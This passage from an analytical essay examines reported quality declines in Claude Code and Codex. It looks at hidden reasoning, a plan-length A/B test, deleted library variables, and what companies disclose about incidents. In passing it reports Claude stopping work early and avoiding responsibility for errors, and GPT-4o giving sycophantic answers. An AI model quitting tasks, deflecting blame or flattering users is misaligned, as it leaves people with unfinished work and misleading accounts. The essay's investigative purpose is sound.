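Most of the decline came before Anthropic hid any reasoning, and so did most of the drop in the reasoning's estimated length. That estimate fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. Once Anthropic had hidden all of the text, the estimate was 600. A change that began on 5 March can't have caused a drop in February. The analysis notes the earlier drop, but concludes that hiding the text made the drop invisible to users.

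The estimates of length are uncertain. Each reasoning block has a signature, a string of characters whose length had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the visible text. The analysis uses this relationship to estimate the length of hidden text. But the correlation could be measured only in blocks with visible text, so the estimates rely on the assumption that hiding the text didn't change the relationship.

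The work had changed too. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and recorded API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Running more sessions without close supervision could increase both hasty edits and the user's frustration, even if the model hadn't changed. The good period also contains far fewer edits. Its 6.2% represents 72 edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with nearly 15,000 in the later period.

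A user wrote a script to catch Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility for an error. It found 173 cases after 8 March and none before. But the user had written its list of phrases in response to incidents from the bad period, so it was best at finding the wording that had become common then. It would have been fairer to have people judge a random sample of endings from both periods without knowing the dates.

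The analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high, because the estimated length varied more by hour after the hiding began, but that increase depends on two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks. The median for the hour with the longest reasoning was 8.8 times the median for the hour with the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before the hiding. Without those two hours, the ratio is still about 2.6.

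#### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, answered on the discussion site Hacker News under the name bcherny. He said the change only hid reasoning from the display, did not affect how much the model reasoned, and made the program faster because Claude Code no longer needed summaries of the reasoning. He also said stored transcripts would lack the reasoning text, which could have misled Claude when it analysed them.

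Cherny offered two other explanations for the drop in reasoning. On 9 February, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. On 3 March, or 4 March by Anthropic's later account, the default effort fell to medium. The switch to adaptive thinking fits the timing of the February decline reasonably well. The lower default came too late to explain that decline, although it could have made matters worse in March.

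The analysis's author replied in the same discussion that he had turned adaptive thinking off and set effort to maximum. If those settings had been in place since early February, neither of Cherny's explanations would work. But he didn't say when he had chosen them, and he may well have done so only after noticing a decline. He also said the model was now reasoning about a tenth as deeply as before, but his own figures suggest about a quarter.

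Anthropic knew from its code what the display change did. Outsiders couldn't inspect the servers, but they could partly check Cherny's answer. If the display change had reduced the reasoning, the estimated length of the reasoning should have fallen as more blocks became hidden, but it hardly moved.

#### Comparing sessions from the same day

On 7 and 8 March, the logs contained both hidden and visible reasoning. Comparing sessions with hidden reasoning to those with visible reasoning on the same day could have separated the effect of hiding from anything that affected all sessions, such as the user's change of projects or an earlier change to the model. If Cherny was right, the model should have read as many files per edit in the sessions with hidden reasoning as in the others, and fewer if hiding came with less reasoning.

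The logs probably contain enough data to detect a rise from 24.2% to 33.7% in the share of edits made to unread files, the difference between the analysis's middle and late periods. Detecting that rise takes about 350 independent edits in each group, and the logs contain roughly 930 edits a day for the period from 8 March. But edits in the same session are not independent, so edits from a few long sessions would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent edits. The published analysis does not compare the groups.

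The comparison could still fail to separate the effect of hiding the reasoning from that of the lower effort default. If both changes arrived with a new version of Claude Code, sessions on the old version would have had visible reasoning and high effort, while those on the new one would have had hidden reasoning and medium effort. An investigator would need to record each session's version and effort setting, and compare only sessions that matched on both.

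Random assignment would have been better, and an outsider could have done it. Claude Code's `showThinkingSummaries` setting turns the hiding off. The team could have tossed a coin before each session to decide whether to use the setting, kept the effort fixed, and given both groups similar tasks. This experiment would test only the display change, because the setting wouldn't restore whatever else had been different in early February.

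The tasks should also be the same in both groups. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a way to compare API providers by repeating fixed tasks and recording which tool the model chooses. Its measure adds up the squared differences between the shares of each choice. Suppose that on one task a model reads a file first 70% of the time and edits immediately 30% of the time, and that later the shares are 40% and 60%. The measure is then

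$$(0.7-0.4)^2 + (0.3-0.6)^2 = 0.18$$

This would have measured something close to the number of files read per edit, without the effect of changes in the user's projects, but the team would have had to start saving results before there was a problem.

### The shortened plans of March 2026

Laurenzo's team also couldn't know which experiments Anthropic was running in the same weeks. In mid-March, a Claude Code user noticed that Claude was writing much shorter plans in plan mode, where it proposes the steps of a task before starting. An Anthropic engineer then confirmed that the user was part of an A/B test.

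Before that, the user had asked Claude about the plans. Claude replied that it had instructions to limit them to 40 lines, leave out any section on context, and delete prose before file paths. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, because the model may invent a plausible explanation for what it just did. The user also examined the program, which can be better evidence if it contains the text of the instructions. Anthropic's terms restrict decompiling its software, and the user later removed those details from the public post.

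Testing many accounts would have worked well here, since a 40-line limit is easy to recognise. Suppose 70% of ordinary plans for some large task are longer than 40 lines. Only about 0.2% of unexposed accounts would then produce five short plans in a row, so 45 volunteers who each requested five plans could have found the exposed accounts with 225 requests. The volunteers would need to use plan mode in the same project, because plans for a simple project may never need more than 40 lines.

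The engineer's confirmation established who had caused the short plans, which no outside test could have done as firmly, but it didn't establish that the short plans made the resulting code worse. A short plan may leave out something important or only text that nobody reads. To find out, a tester would have to give the same tasks to exposed and unexposed accounts and run the finished code.

The test could also have affected other people's research. A company that compared Claude Code with a rival that month might have rejected Claude Code because of instructions that most customers never had. If Laurenzo's team was in the test, shorter plans might have contributed to its March results, but not its February ones.

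### The slow tools in Codex

John Zachary Fitch investigated a simpler problem, because he could compare the same command with and without the suspected cause. Some users of OpenAI's Codex found that calculations took far longer when Codex ran the programs than when they ran them themselves. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced the slowdown to a change in the Codex client that first reached users on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43.0.

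The change was a security measure that made Codex delete certain environment variables when it started. These are settings that a program passes to programs it starts. Two of them, `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` and `DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH`, list places to look for shared libraries. Without them, a program that Codex started might not find the fast math library installed on the computer and would use a slower one without reporting an error. Some programs would calculate on the ordinary processor instead of the graphics chip.

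Most users were unaffected, because the problem required a recent Codex client, libraries in an unusual place and a task that used those libraries. This is an interaction, like the one between new weights and a new configuration, but the client and the libraries were both on the user's computer, where an outsider could change them.

Fitch tested for the fault by printing the variables in an ordinary terminal, where they were present, and again through Codex, where they were missing. He then timed a calculation that depended on the libraries. It took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, or 11.3 times as long. He also mentions slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but gives no individual timings.

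He was explaining a failure on a particular machine, not estimating how common it was, so he didn't need to know how many people used Codex. Random sampling wasn't a problem either, because the variables were missing every time. The client's source code is public, so he could find the change that deleted the variables.

OpenAI accepted the explanation. Fitch reported the fault on 8 January 2026, and the company merged a fix the next day. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI credits his investigation and says the missing variables had made some programs more than ten times slower. In its description of the fix, OpenAI cites a second user report and says it had added the security measure as a precaution, not in response to a known threat.

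#### Why OpenAI's own investigation missed it

The fault had been active for a month when OpenAI published the results of its Codex investigation. Tibo reports that OpenAI tested every client version from 0.40 onward, including the last versions without the fault and the first with it. Those tests would have missed the fault if the test machines kept their libraries in the usual places, or if the tasks didn't need those libraries. OpenAI has not said whether either was the case.

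The code also skipped the security measure in debug builds, which programmers use to look for faults. An engineer who tried to reproduce the slowdown in one would have found the variables intact. The released version deleted the variables before the main program started, so ordinary logging began too late to record the deletion.

Fitch writes that OpenAI's team "walked away without a root cause", but his finding doesn't show that this bug caused the complaints of autumn 2025. Many were about the quality of the model's work, and slow libraries would mostly affect speed. The bug may still be connected to those complaints, since a shorter version of *Ghost in the Codex Machine* lists timeouts among its effects, and Tibo had found that Codex sometimes retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI could test this by checking whether those retries were concentrated among users with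 the affected library setups and became less common after version 0.80.0. Neither Fitch nor OpenAI has published how many users were affected.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders depend on companies' incident reports for the facts they can't measure, and the reports vary in how much they include:

| Incident | Dates | Shares | Unaffected or less affected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, summer 2025 | Start and end of each fault, with one start uncertain by a day | Requests and Claude Code users for the routing error, none for the other two faults | Amazon and Google customers for one fault, Amazon customers for another |
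| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Start and end of each change | None | API |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Release, prompt patch and rollback | None for sycophantic answers | None |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | No start dates for the faults | Under 0.25% of sessions for one bug | None, but a list of changes that did no harm |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | Model launches and the end of the Nerdy setting | Nerdy's share of responses and of goblin mentions | Other personalities, with far fewer goblins |
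| Grok on X, July 2025 | Start to the hour, and duration | None | Other services based on Grok |

Companies report the percentage affected more often than the total. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave the number of ChatGPT users but not the number who received sycophantic answers. A figure such as "under 0.25% of sessions" shows that a bug was rare, but without the total number of sessions, an outsider can't tell whether it affected a few hundred sessions or hundreds of thousands, or whether it could account for the number of complaints.

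An outsider can check some of these claims long after the incident. If old versions of a client program are still available and the company's servers still accept them, someone can install the versions from before and after a change and compare them. A tester who can't inspect the servers can still record the traffic between them and the program, as benvanik did to confirm that the servers had stopped sending reasoning text. Such a recording can reveal an added instruction or a shortened history, but not which weights produced the reply.

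The percentages are much harder to check. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, an outsider would have needed about 373 new conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and nothing in the answer would have identified the server. Someone who found a few bad answers in those conversations couldn't have confirmed the 0.8% or ruled out a figure several times as high.

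Claims about unaffected groups are easier to test, but usually only while the incident lasts. During those weeks in 2026, someone could have sent the same coding tasks through Claude Code and the API, with the effort set explicitly in both, and compared the results. After Anthropic reversed its changes, that comparison required saved answers to identical prompts, with the dates, client version and settings recorded. Claude Code deletes its local session logs after a set period by default, and benvanik had already lost most of his January records when he began looking for the decline.
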